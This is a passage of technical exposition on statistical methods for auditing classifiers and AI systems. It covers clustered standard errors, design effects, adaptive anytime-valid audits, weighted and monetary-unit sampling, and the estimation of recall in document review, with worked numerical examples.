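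In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) set different standards for certifying that a model performs well on a group and for flagging that it performs badly. A false certificate does more damage than a false flag, so they want all the bounds for certificates to hold at once. For flags, they control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. They applied this to COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people and 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, and held the expected share of false flags to 10%. Their first method for certificates gave useless bounds for all but the largest groups. The refined version needs a minimum group size, and it adjusts less closely to groups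 smaller than that.

Another safeguard is to look for patterns in one half of the data and check them in the other. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine this with a test of what chance can produce. They take a property such as "needs three lookups", shuffle its yes and no labels among the questions, and measure the gap in error rates that arises by chance. They check a property in the second half only if its real gap is unusually large compared with those from shuffled labels. In a test with 160 questions about linked tables, a model got 65% wrong when the answer took a long chain of lookups and 7.5% wrong otherwise, and the method confirmed this pattern. On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, it confirmed no patterns.

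An audit that finds no failing group in a benchmark may have been too small to detect one. In simulations with benchmark-sized samples, Repantis and colleagues detected a true gap of ten percentage points less than 4% of the time. The gap had to be 36 to 47 points for them to detect it 80% of the time. When they shuffled the errors to remove all real patterns, the method falsely confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs.

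### When some errors cost more than others

Suppose that 20 of the 200,000 documents decide the case. A random sample of 1,800 has only about a 17% chance of including any of them. Missing all 20 also barely changes the classifier's recall. If the classifier found 16,000 of the 20,000 relevant documents but none of these 20, correcting it to find them too would raise recall from 80% to 80.1%.

A loss-weighted error rate takes the stakes into account. Let eᵢ be 1 if the decision on item i is wrong and 0 otherwise, as before, and let wᵢ be the cost of getting that item wrong. The weighted rate is

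Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose that each of the 20 decisive documents counts as much as 1,000 ordinary relevant ones, so the weights of the 20,000 relevant documents add up to 39,980. Two classifiers that each miss 4,000 relevant documents have the same unweighted recall, 80%. If the first misses only ordinary documents, its weighted recall is 90%. If the second misses all 20 decisive documents and 3,980 ordinary ones, its weighted recall is 40%.

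A simple random sample can estimate the weighted loss without bias, since the proof for the error rate also works with wᵢeᵢ in place of eᵢ. But the estimate varies widely from sample to sample. If the classifier missed the decisive documents, five samples out of six contain none of them and give an estimate that is too low, while the sixth gives one that is far too high. Drawing items with probability proportional to their weight fixes this. The unweighted share of errors among the items drawn is then an unbiased estimate of the weighted error rate, because each draw selects item i with probability wᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

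Auditors do this with monetary-unit sampling, in which the sampling unit is the dollar, so a $40 transaction has 40 chances of selection and a $4,000 transaction has 4,000. Dummies' *How Does Monetary Unit Sampling Work?* (2016) describes a company whose books show that customers owe it $300,000, and an auditor who draws a sample of 96. If the auditor draws 96 dollars at random and every one belongs to a correctly recorded debt, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/96 on the overstated share, or about $9,400. Many auditors instead take every 3,125th dollar (300,000 ÷ 96) from a random starting point, which guarantees that any debt of $3,125 or more enters the sample.

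Monetary unit sampling needs a value for each item before anyone checks it, and it works only if that recorded value is a good guide to the possible loss. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a manual for audit software, recommends it where misstatements are few and overstatements are more common than understatements. A $10,000 debt recorded as $10 will almost never be selected, and a debt missing from the books cannot be. Auditors therefore test zero and negative balances separately, as AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* explains, and may use these tests to look for omitted transactions.

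Document reviewers have a harder version of this problem, because documents have no recorded dollar value. The classifier's relevance score is a bad substitute for finding its misses, since a decisive document scored near zero would rarely be sampled, like a debt recorded as $10. A lawyer may have better information. Suppose the lawyer lists the 2,000 documents that key people wrote in the crucial weeks, and a reviewer reads a random 1,000 of them. If five of the 20 decisive documents are on the list, the reviewer will see at least one of them 97% of the time. Whether a missed document would matter in court is a separate legal question.

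### Errors that strike together

Correlation also affects how much the total loss varies from one batch of work to the next, even when the long-run error rate stays the same. Suppose a company pays 10,000 bills a month, each has a 1% chance of an error, and an error costs $100. The average monthly loss is $10,000 whether or not the errors are correlated. With N bills, error probability p, cost c and an average correlation ρ between errors, Brus's formula for correlated observations gives the monthly loss a variance of

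c² × N × p(1 − p) × {1 + (N − 1)ρ}.

With independent errors, the standard deviation is about $1,000, so nearly every month costs between $7,000 and $13,000. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about $10,000. With perfect correlation, the company loses nothing in 99% of months and $1 million in the other 1%. A firm that can absorb a loss of $50,000 but not $1 million needs to know how correlated the errors are, which the average error rate does not show.

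Correlated errors can also remove the protection of having several chances to find the same fact. Suppose ten emails each prove the fact, and the classifier has a 20% chance of missing any one of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is about one in ten million. If the emails share a feature that makes the classifier miss all or none of them, the chance is 20%.

### Adaptive auditing

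An auditor who suspects that a system is failing on some group will want to check more items where errors have turned up and stop when the case is clear. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this. Someone who recalculates a p-value after every check, and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, will eventually raise a false alarm even if the system is fine. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that lets the auditor choose freely which group to check next and when to stop, while keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5%.

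The auditor sets a minimum accuracy q and a minimum group size, which is 5% of the population in the experiments. The auditor then tests the hypothesis that every group of at least that size has an accuracy of at least q by betting against it, starting with a stake of 1. Before each check, the auditor picks a group, guesses an accuracy γ below q for it, and draws an item at random from the group. The auditor multiplies the stake by γ/q if the AI system got the item right, and by (1 − γ)/(1 − q) if it got the item wrong.

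With q = 0.85 and γ = 0.5, a correct answer shrinks the stake to 59% of its size and an error multiplies it by 3.3. If the group's true accuracy is exactly 85%, the average multiplier is

0.85 × (0.5/0.85) + 0.15 × (0.5/0.15) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1,

and if the accuracy is higher, the average is below 1. So as long as no group is failing, the auditor can't expect to gain on any bet, however cleverly earlier results guided the choice of group. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. When it does reach 20, the auditor can stop and declare that the system has a failing group. Three errors in a row at the start would be enough, and against a group with 50% accuracy it takes roughly ten checks.

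Early bets usually lose because the auditor doesn't yet know where to look. The best-performing version of the test spreads the initial stake over many possible starting times, so that losses during the search don't use up the whole stake, and adjusts γ as results come in. In the experiments, the auditor was a program that predicted accuracy from the text of each item and retrained after every check. It drew from the 5% of items with the lowest predicted accuracy if those predictions were below q, and explored more widely otherwise.

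Zhou and colleagues first tested adaptive auditing on 448 hard science questions, with right and wrong answers simulated so that accuracy was low in chemistry. The adaptive auditors detected the failing group much more often than auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance, and an auditor who was told the weak area at the start needed only 15 to 25 checks. They then tested a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations on 88% of 2,268 decisions, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the threshold q of 83%. The auditing program was not given the categories' accuracies, yet it concentrated its checks on the weak ones.

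A second bet, in the opposite direction, allows the system to pass. It starts only after a set number of checks (40 in the main experiments) because, as Zhou and colleagues prove, no valid test can do better than chance before then. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failing group because they hadn't found it. A pass applies to the whole system only if the auditor's strategy is sure to find a failing group eventually, and even then only in the limit of a very long search. When the auditor writes test items instead of drawing them from real data, the result applies to the mix of items the auditor wrote.

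The definition of a failing group also needs care when the population is a fixed collection, because any large enough subset counts, including one that consists mostly of errors. With a minimum size of 5% and a minimum accuracy of 85%, a classifier whose decisions are already fixed has a failing subset whenever its overall error rate is above 0.75% (15% of 5%). The classifier in the running example, with 4% errors, would fail by definition, so the useful result of the audit would be the group that the search identified, such as the scanned forms. On the other hand, if a classifier is wrong on one group of 200 documents and right on everything else, even the worst 5% of the collection has an accuracy of 98%. To catch that group, the auditor would have to set a much smaller minimum size, which would make the search harder.

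## Clustered samples and their wider margins of error

The proof that correlated errors don't affect the margin of error of a simple random sample relied on every pair of documents having the same chance of entering the sample together. Many samples don't meet that condition. An email is easier to judge next to the messages it answers, so a reviewer may draw whole threads. A hospital may test a classifier on every scan of a few dozen patients, and a test of a language model may ask ten questions about one passage. Each thread, patient or passage is a cluster, a group of items that share features, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. In such samples, correlated errors do widen the margin of error, sometimes by a factor of three or more.

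### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Suppose the discard set of 180,000 documents consists of 9,000 threads of 20. A reviewer draws 90 threads at random and reads all 1,800 documents in them. Each document still has a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so the share of misses in the sample is an unbiased estimate of elusion. But documents from the same thread always enter the sample together, which changes the variance.

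The size of the change depends on how alike the documents in a thread are. With eᵢ as before (1 for a miss, 0 otherwise) and p for the elusion, the intraclass correlation is

ρ = [average of (eᵢ − p)(eⱼ − p) over all pairs within a thread] ÷ p(1 − p).

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is 1 if every thread consists entirely of misses or has none, and about 0 if the misses fall across threads as if by chance. If one document in a thread is a miss, the probability that another document in that thread is also a miss is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the overall miss rate. With p = 2.2% and ρ = 0.5, that probability is 51%.

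Now take k threads of m documents each. The variance of a single thread's miss rate has m terms for the documents themselves and m(m − 1) terms for the ordered pairs:

(1/m²) × [m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)/m × {1 + (m − 1)ρ}.

The sample's miss rate is the average of k such thread rates, so its variance is

p(1 − p)/(km) × {1 + (m − 1)ρ}.

The first factor is the variance for a simple random sample of km documents, without the small correction for population size. The term in braces is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It has the same form as Brus's formula for correlated observations, but Brus's variance came from a model of how the values arose, while the variance here comes from sampling the threads. The reviewer therefore needs the design effect even to estimate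 elusion in this discard set alone.

With 20 documents per thread and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,800 documents give as much information as about 171 independent ones (1,800 ÷ 10.5).

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error of elusion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,800 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 923 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 621 | 0.59 |
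| 0.5 | 10.5 | 171 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 1.5 |

The extra error comes from chance variation in how many threads with misses the sample contains. If the 4,000 misses are in 380 of the 9,000 threads, ten or eleven to a thread, ρ is about 0.5. A sample of 90 threads will contain about four of these 380 on average, but it could easily contain two or six, and each one moves the estimate by 0.6 percentage points.

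Reading more documents per thread helps very little. With 90 threads and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size can't exceed 90 ÷ 0.5 = 180, however long the threads are. Drawing more threads and reading only part of each works much better. Five random documents from each of 360 threads also make 1,800, but the design effect falls to 3 and the effective sample size rises to 600.

Cluster sampling can also bias the estimate itself. A reviewer who picks random documents and then reads the whole thread around each one will draw long threads too often. The reviewer has to correct for this, for example by averaging the threads' miss rates with equal weight.

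A less obvious bias arises when an error involves two clusters. Binette, York and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, studied software that decides which patents belong to the same inventor. It typically errs by merging two people with similar names, and a small sample of inventors rarely includes both. In a test where the true precision was 52%, the precision calculated from sampled inventors was usually close to 100% and never below 80%. Binette and colleagues removed nearly all of this bias with estimators that account for how the inventors were sampled. The same bias could affect a review of software that finds duplicate documents.

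### Cluster-robust standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

In practice the reviewer doesn't know ρ, and threads differ in length. The cluster-robust standard error avoids both problems by measuring directly how much the clusters vary:

1. Calculate the error rate ê over all n items in the sample.
2. Subtract ê from each eᵢ.
3. Add up these differences within each cluster.
4. Square each cluster's total, and add up the squares.
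5. Take the square root and divide by n.

If errors within a cluster are unrelated, the differences tend to cancel in step 3. But if the errors tend to occur together, a cluster with many errors has a large total, and squaring makes it even larger.

Suppose four of the reviewer's 90 threads have ten misses each and the other 86 have none. The estimate of elusion is 40 ÷ 1,800, or 2.2%. A thread with no misses has a total of 0 − 20 × 0.022 = −0.44, and a thread with ten has a total of 10 − 0.44 = 9.56. The squares of the 90 totals add up to about 382, of which 365 comes from the four threads with misses. The square root of that sum is 19.5, and dividing it by 1,800 gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The ordinary formula would give 0.35 percentage points.

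The same steps work for precision if the reviewer uses only the documents that the classifier marked. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) covers accuracy, recall and many other measures in one framework by treating each as a function of the cells of the four-outcome table. The method allows any correlation within clusters but assumes that the clusters are independent of one another, so if scans belong to visits and visits belong to patients, the patient must be the cluster. Groupings that cross, such as emails that share a thread with some messages and a sender with others, need a more elaborate version of the method.

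The cluster bootstrap gets an interval by simulation:

1. Draw 90 threads at random from the 90 in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate the miss rate over all the documents in the threads drawn, counting a thread twice if it came up twice.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

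For the sample with four bad threads, the range is 0.6% to 4.4%. Resampling single documents instead of threads would break up the clusters and make the interval much too narrow. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a cluster bootstrap to test AI systems that review research papers. They paired better papers with worse ones, as judged by measures such as citations and reviewers' scores, and checked whether the system made more comments on the worse paper. One paper can appear in many pairs, so they resampled papers rather than pairs. The best system was right for 83% of pairs, with an interval from 73% to 91%.

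### Too few clusters

Both methods estimate the variation between clusters from the sample, and they do this badly when the sample has few clusters. If the reviewer had drawn only ten threads, there would be a 65% chance of drawing none of the 380 bad ones. The cluster-robust standard error would then be zero. The bootstrap interval would also have zero width, since resampling clean threads produces only clean threads.

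Samples that do contain errors have a milder form of the problem. A sample that happens to include too few bad clusters gives both an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small, so the interval is too narrow. The calculation also makes clusters look more alike than they are, because it measures each cluster's distance from a sample average that the same clusters helped to determine. *GYROval* cites a guide by the economists Cameron and Miller for a minimum of about 50 clusters. It warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

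For a sample with no errors, the rule of three still works if the reviewer counts threads. If 90 random threads are all clean, the upper 95% bound on the share of threads that contain any miss is 3/90, or 3.3%. When the threads are equally long, elusion can't exceed that share, so the same bound applies to it. Counting documents would give a bound of 3/1,800, or 0.17%, which would be valid only for a simple random sample of documents.

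### How badly the usual intervals fail

Hong and colleagues simulated classifiers with known performance to measure coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value. They generated 2,000 datasets for each setting, with 25 to 200 clusters of 100 to 300 items. In some settings all items in a cluster were equally correlated, and in others the correlation weakened as items got farther apart in a sequence. The table gives the coverage of the intervals for precision with 25 clusters.

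| Correlation within clusters | Share of positive items | Coverage ignoring clusters | Coverage of cluster-robust intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, 0.5 | 50% | 37.1% | 91.9% |
| Equal, 0.8 | 50% | 23.6% | 91.7% |
| Fading, 0.5 | 50% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| Fading, 0.8 | 50% | 80.5% | 93.7% |
| Equal, 0.5 | 20% | 44.6% | 85.4% |
| Equal, 0.8 | 20% | 28.1% | 84.8% |

(These correlations belong to hidden variables from which the simulation generated the classifier's results. They aren't the intraclass correlation of the errors and don't fit into the design effect formula.)

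In the worst of these settings, the precision estimates had a true standard error of 6.0 percentage points, but the ordinary formula gave 0.9. The estimates themselves were nearly unbiased. The formula understated the standard error only slightly when correlation faded quickly, because most pairs of items in a long cluster were then almost unrelated.

Collecting more data doesn't fix intervals that ignore clusters. With equal correlation of 0.8 and balanced classes, their coverage for recall was about 20% with both 50 and 200 clusters, because the true standard error and the ordinary formula's estimate of it shrink at the same rate. In the same settings, the cluster-robust intervals had 94% to 95% coverage for recall.

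The robust intervals did much worse when only 1% of items were positive. Hong and colleagues tested this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. With strong, equal correlation, the intervals contained the true F1 score only 41% to 47% of the time with 25 clusters, and only 80% to 82% of the time with 200. Document review collections often have few relevant documents, so 50 clusters will often be too few for them.

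Accounting for clustering can also change a decision. Hong and colleagues trained a small model to recognize six activities, such as walking and sitting, from smartphone sensor data, and tested it on 25 people with several hundred measurements each. They asked whether its average F1 score over the activities exceeded 75.5%, a threshold they chose for illustration. The estimate was 77.4%. If every measurement counted as independent, the standard error was 0.4 points and the p-value was below 0.001, so the model passed. When they treated each person's measurements as a cluster, the standard error rose to 2.0 points and the p-value to 0.18, so there was no longer good evidence that the score exceeded the threshold.

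### Clustered errors in language-model evaluation

Social scientists have long used clustered standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced them to the evaluation of language models, where developers often reported scores with no margin of error. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM asks the same mathematics problems in several languages. Squaring the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one gives the design effect, and dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective number of questions.

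| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective number of independent questions is only about a third of RACE-H's. Miller concluded that Meta's published confidence intervals for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow.

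Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. An evaluator who asks each of 200 questions ten times doesn't have 2,000 independent results, so Miller recommends averaging the ten results for each question and treating the 200 averages as the data. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates clustered errors from ordinary evaluation results. The paper attributes Miller's factor of three to repeated answers, but Miller measured it on questions that share a passage.

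The main criticism has been that Miller's formulas need a lot of data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that many specialized tests have only tens or hundreds of questions, because good questions are expensive to write. In their simulations with up to 100 questions, clustered intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level. For clustered questions they recommend Bayesian intervals, which come from an explicit model of how much performance varies between clusters. This is sensible for a small test, but the interval then depends on the model's assumptions, which are hard to check with only a handful of clusters.

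### This population or new clusters

Miller assumes that a test's questions come from a much larger, unseen set of possible questions, because the test is meant to measure a skill. Miller therefore estimates a long-run rate, not the realised rate on the test's own questions. With clustered data, the long-run rate is the rate on new clusters.

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 scans from 25 patients, and a reviewer checks a simple random sample of 1,000 scans. The ordinary standard error is correct for estimating the error rate on the 5,000 scans, however similar each patient's scans are. But the reviewer needs a cluster-robust standard error to estimate the error rate on future patients, and it is less reliable here because the data come from only 25 clusters. *GYROval* cites Abadie and colleagues for the general principle that the need for clustering depends on how the data were selected, not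 just on correlation within groups.

The new clusters must also come from the same source as the old ones. If the claim is about a new hospital, all 25 patients belong to one cluster, and data from one hospital can't be used to estimate how much hospitals differ. The same problem arises when past decisions share a cause.

Cross-validation can also misestimate accuracy on new clusters even when its estimate for the old ones is accurate. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a model has learned to recognize individual patients by their scars but has learned no signs of the disease itself. If an analyst withholds scans at random, other scans of the same patients remain in the training data, so the model recognizes those patients and classifies every withheld scan correctly. On new patients its predictions are no better than chance, and it is wrong half the time.

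Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, derive the size of this bias. Cross-validation is unbiased if new cases relate to the training data in the same way as the withheld cases do. So correlation within the training data isn't enough to make it biased. When only the correlation with the training data differs, and the loss is squared error (which equals the error rate for yes-or-no predictions), the gap is

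error on new cases − cross-validation error = 2 × [Cov(ŷ, y) for withheld cases − Cov(ŷ, y) for new cases],

on average, where ŷ is the prediction and y the truth. In the example with scars, predictions and truth match perfectly for withheld scans, so their covariance is 0.25. For new patients it is zero if the model guesses each answer half the time. The gap is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is exactly the rise in the error rate from 0 to 50%.

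*Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) analysed squared error. Yuval and Rosset extended the result to other measures and to any learning method, including neural networks. They correct the bias by estimating the gap and adding it to the cross-validation error. One way to estimate the gap is to fit a statistical model of the clusters, simulate many datasets from it, and calculate the covariances in each. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the model describes the clusters.

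A simpler remedy is to withhold whole clusters, so that the model never trains on other scans of the patients it is tested on. The split should match the intended use. In Yuval and Rosset's example, data are collected from the same sources on several days. An analyst would withhold whole days to predict new days for known sources, or whole sources to predict new sources. If the hospital only wants to classify more scans of the same patients, withholding whole patients would make the error look too high, as spatial cross-validation did for the map of the Amazon.

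## Estimating recall when the target is rare

A reviewer who draws single documents at random avoids the wider margins of error that come with clusters, but may still get only a rough estimate of recall. To estimate precision, the reviewer samples from the list of documents that the classifier marked. No such list exists for recall, because its denominator includes the relevant documents that the classifier discarded. In the running example, the 180,000 discarded documents include 4,000 relevant ones, so a reviewer has to read 45 on average to find one, and about ten times as many if relevant documents are ten times rarer.

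### Three estimators of recall

The simplest method is direct sampling. The reviewer draws a random sample from the whole collection, keeps the documents that turn out to be relevant, and calculates what share of them the classifier marked. These documents are a simple random sample of all the relevant ones, so the estimate is unbiased as long as the sample contains at least one. For a margin of five points either way, with true recall r, the reviewer needs

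r(1 − r) × (1.96/0.05)²

relevant documents. This gives the familiar 385 in the worst case, when recall is 50%, and 246 when recall is 80%. Finding 385 takes about 3,850 draws at 10% prevalence, as before, but about 38,500 at 1%.

People sometimes apply the sample size of 385 to all the records checked, when the precision of a recall estimate depends on the number of relevant ones. For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, a language model screened 2,245 records and two people checked 385 of them. The model's recall on those 385 was 99.1%, with one miss, so only about 110 of them were relevant. Even if those were a random sample of all the relevant records, the 95% confidence interval would extend down to about 95%. The checkers also verified everything the model had kept but only a sample of what it had excluded, so the one miss represents several in the full set, and a weighted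 estimate of recall would be lower than 99.1%.

With separate samples, the reviewer draws one random sample from the marked documents and another from the discard set. Let R₁ be the number of relevant documents that the classifier marked and R₀ the number it missed. The reviewer estimates each by multiplying the size of the set by the share of relevant documents in its sample, and then calculates

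recall = R₁ / (R₁ + R₀).

People often read every marked document anyway, and then they know R₁ exactly. Suppose they do this in the running example and confirm the 16,000 true finds. As before, a random sample of 1,800 from the discard set will usually contain between 28 and 52 misses. Each miss represents 100 documents, so the estimate of R₀ will usually lie between 2,800 and 5,200, and the estimate of recall between about 75% and 85%.

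Medical researchers use the same design to check software that finds patients with a given condition in hospital records. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, review all the patients whom the software flagged and a random sample of the others. Their standard error for recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is

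R₁/(R₁ + R₀)² × (standard error of R₀).

In the running example, R₀ has a standard error of 625 documents, so recall has a standard error of 16,000/20,000² × 625, or 2.5 percentage points. If the reviewer read a random 400 of the marked documents instead of all 20,000, the standard error of recall would rise only from 2.50 to 2.53 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the discard set.

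The reviewer must not pool the two sets of documents as if they were one sample, because this overstates recall. In the running example, pooling 16,000 finds with the 40 sampled misses would give a recall of 99.8%. In simulations with 3,000 patients each, Tang and colleagues found that pooling overestimated recall by 12.9 percentage points on average. Weighting each sampled patient correctly reduced the error to about half a point.

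The estimate is much less precise when relevant documents are rarer. Suppose only 2,000 of the 200,000 documents are relevant, and the classifier marked 2,000 and found 1,600 of the relevant ones. Recall is still 80%, but the 198,000 discarded documents now contain only 400 misses. A sample of 1,800 would include three or four of them on average. If it includes four, the estimate of recall is 78%, and an interval calculated like the one for the three bad invoices runs from about 59% to 93%. To restore a margin of five points, the reviewer would have to read about 18,000 discarded documents.

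The last estimator combines prevalence with elusion. Reviewers often estimate prevalence from a random sample drawn before they have a classifier. Later they estimate elusion from a sample of the discard set. They then put both figures into the formula that relates recall to elusion, using prevalence × collection size as the number of relevant documents.

This is convenient, but it usually gives a worse estimate from the same amount of reading. With separate samples, an overestimate of the misses also raises the estimated number of relevant documents, which reduces the effect on recall. Here that number comes from another sample with its own error. If a prevalence sample of 400 contains 28 relevant documents instead of the expected 40, the estimated total falls from 20,000 to 14,000, and an accurate estimate of 4,000 misses then gives a recall of 71% instead of 80%. If the estimated misses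 exceed the estimated total, recall is negative. The formula also assumes that people applied the same standard of relevance to both samples, which may be months apart.

| Method | Documents read in the running example | Standard error of recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 2,200 from the whole collection | 2.7 |
| Separate samples | 400 marked, 1,800 discarded | 2.5 |
| Prevalence with elusion | 400 from the whole collection, 1,800 discarded | 4.3 |

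Separate samples do only slightly better than direct sampling because 90% of a random sample of the whole collection comes from the discard set anyway. Their advantage grows when recall is low or when the classifier marks a large part of the collection. They also give a much better estimate of precision, since a direct sample of 2,200 would include only about 220 marked documents.

### Bias and confidence intervals

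Recall estimated from separate samples is a function of the ratio of two estimates, so it is usually slightly biased even when both estimates are unbiased. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example where the bias is large. A search returns 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves 3,000 relevant ones among the other 100,000, so true recall is 25%. A reviewer reads 100 documents from each set, so each relevant document found in the sample of unreturned documents stands for 1,000.

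Suppose the marked sample gives the right figure of 1,000. If the discard sample contains three misses, as it does on average, the estimate of recall is also right, at 25%. With five misses, the estimate falls to 17%. With one it rises to 50%, and with none, which happens about 5% of the time, it is 100%. A shortage of misses raises the estimate more than an equal excess lowers it, so the estimate averages 31% over all possible samples. This bias shrinks quickly as the expected number of misses in the sample grows. In the running example, with 40 expected misses, it is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

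Webber also points out that a developer who only has to report a point estimate has an incentive to use a small sample, because it is less likely to contain a miss and so more likely to suggest perfect recall. A properly calculated confidence interval removes this incentive.

The usual interval, based on the normal distribution, works badly when the discard sample contains few misses, because the distribution of the estimates is then lopsided. Webber compared nine methods and recommended one that works by simulation:

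1. For a discard sample of n documents with k misses, draw a plausible elusion rate from a beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½.
2. Use that rate to simulate how many of the unread discarded documents are misses, and add the k known ones.
3. Do the same for the relevant documents in the marked set.
4. Calculate recall from the two totals.
5. Repeat 40,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

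The halves in effect add half a relevant and half an irrelevant document to each sample, so a sample with no relevant documents no longer implies that elusion is zero. The method is Bayesian, and the simulated totals follow a beta-binomial distribution.

Webber tested the intervals on three kinds of collection, with 1,000 simulated settings of each kind and 1,000 samples per setting. The first kind covered a broad range of conditions. The second imitated large legal searches, with 500,000 to 50 million documents and a prevalence between 0.3% and 11.5%. The third had 1,000 to 10,000 documents, and the reviewer read a large part of them. The table gives results for five of the nine methods, as the average share of 95% intervals that contained the true recall.

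| Method | Broad range | Legal searches | Small collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat recall as a simple proportion | 90% | 70% | 93% |
| Normal approximation | 94% | 86% | 93% |
| Koopman's interval for a ratio | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Beta simulation | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Beta-binomial simulation (recommended) | 95% | 95% | 95% |

In some settings, the results were much worse than these averages. For legal searches, the normal interval's coverage typically differed from 95% by about 20 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the recommended method. In a 2009 round of the TREC Legal Track, a public evaluation of legal search methods, one team's estimated recall was 78%. The normal interval ran from 49% to 107%, even though the team had missed several documents known to be relevant. Webber's interval ran from 45% to 93%.

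The interval can still be wide with a better method of calculation. In the simulated legal searches, the recommended intervals averaged 28 percentage points wide, even though the reviewer read an average of about 4,000 documents. To narrow the interval, most of the sample should come from the discard set, though this makes the estimate of precision less certain. Webber considered a sample of 5,000 documents from a collection of five million, of which the search had returned 500,000, and found that drawing 80% of the sample from the discard set came reasonably close to the narrowest possible interval across a range of conditions.

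Tang and colleagues tested their design on a cohort of 3,336 breast cancer patients. They had reviewed every patient's chart, so they knew the true recall of a program that detects whether the cancer has come back. For recurrence within three years, it was 63.0%. They then estimated recall using only the charts of the flagged patients and a random 125 of the others, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 65.5%, a bias that comes from estimating a ratio, but the typical error of a single estimate was much larger, at 13.6 points. The intervals contained the true recall 97.6% of the time.

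### Using the classifier's scores

Most classifiers give each document a score and mark those above a threshold. Misses are likely to be more common just below the threshold than near zero, and a reviewer can use this to get a better estimate from the same amount of reading. The reviewer divides the discard set by score into groups, called strata, estimates the number of misses in each from a random sample, and adds up the estimates.

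Suppose the discard set consists of 30,000 near-threshold documents with 3,000 misses, a rate of 10%, and 150,000 low-score documents with 1,000 misses, a rate of 0.67%. If stratum h has N_h documents, a miss rate of p_h and a sample of n_h, the variance of the estimated total, ignoring the correction for population size, is

Σ N_h² S_h² / n_h, where S_h² = p_h(1 − p_h).

The reviewer must still decide how to divide 1,800 documents between the strata. Reading one more document in stratum h lowers the variance by about N_h² S_h² / n_h². If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving some of the reading there lowers the overall variance. The best division makes the reduction equal in every stratum, which means that n_h is proportional to N_h × S_h. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Neyman's 1934 article. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation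 in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) explains that Neyman saw that an efficient sample need not be a miniature of the population.

N × S is 30,000 × 0.3 = 9,000 for the near-threshold documents and 150,000 × 0.081, or about 12,200, for the low-score documents. Neyman allocation therefore draws 764 of the 1,800 sampled documents from the near-threshold stratum, although that stratum makes up a sixth of the discard set.

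However, the reviewer has to guess the miss rates from the scores, and the guess may be badly wrong. In the concentrated version of the running example, the classifier might well have given all 4,000 scanned forms a score near zero. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses in each case.

| Design with 1,800 documents | Near-threshold / low-score | 3,000 near-threshold misses, 1,000 low-score | All 4,000 misses low-score |
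|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 300 / 1,500 | 625 | 625 |
| Proportional allocation | 300 / 1,500 | 608 | 624 |
| Neyman allocation, based on the expected misses | 764 / 1,036 | 500 | 750 |

If the scores are a good guide, Neyman allocation does as well as a simple random sample of about 2,800 documents. If the classifier was confidently wrong about all 4,000 misses, the same allocation does only as well as a simple random sample of 1,250. The standard error of the recall estimate is 2.0 percentage points in the first case and 3.0 in the second, compared with 2.5 for the simple random sample. Confident errors with a shared cause therefore make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it, because the reviewer still drew documents at random within each stratum and multiplied by the right factor.

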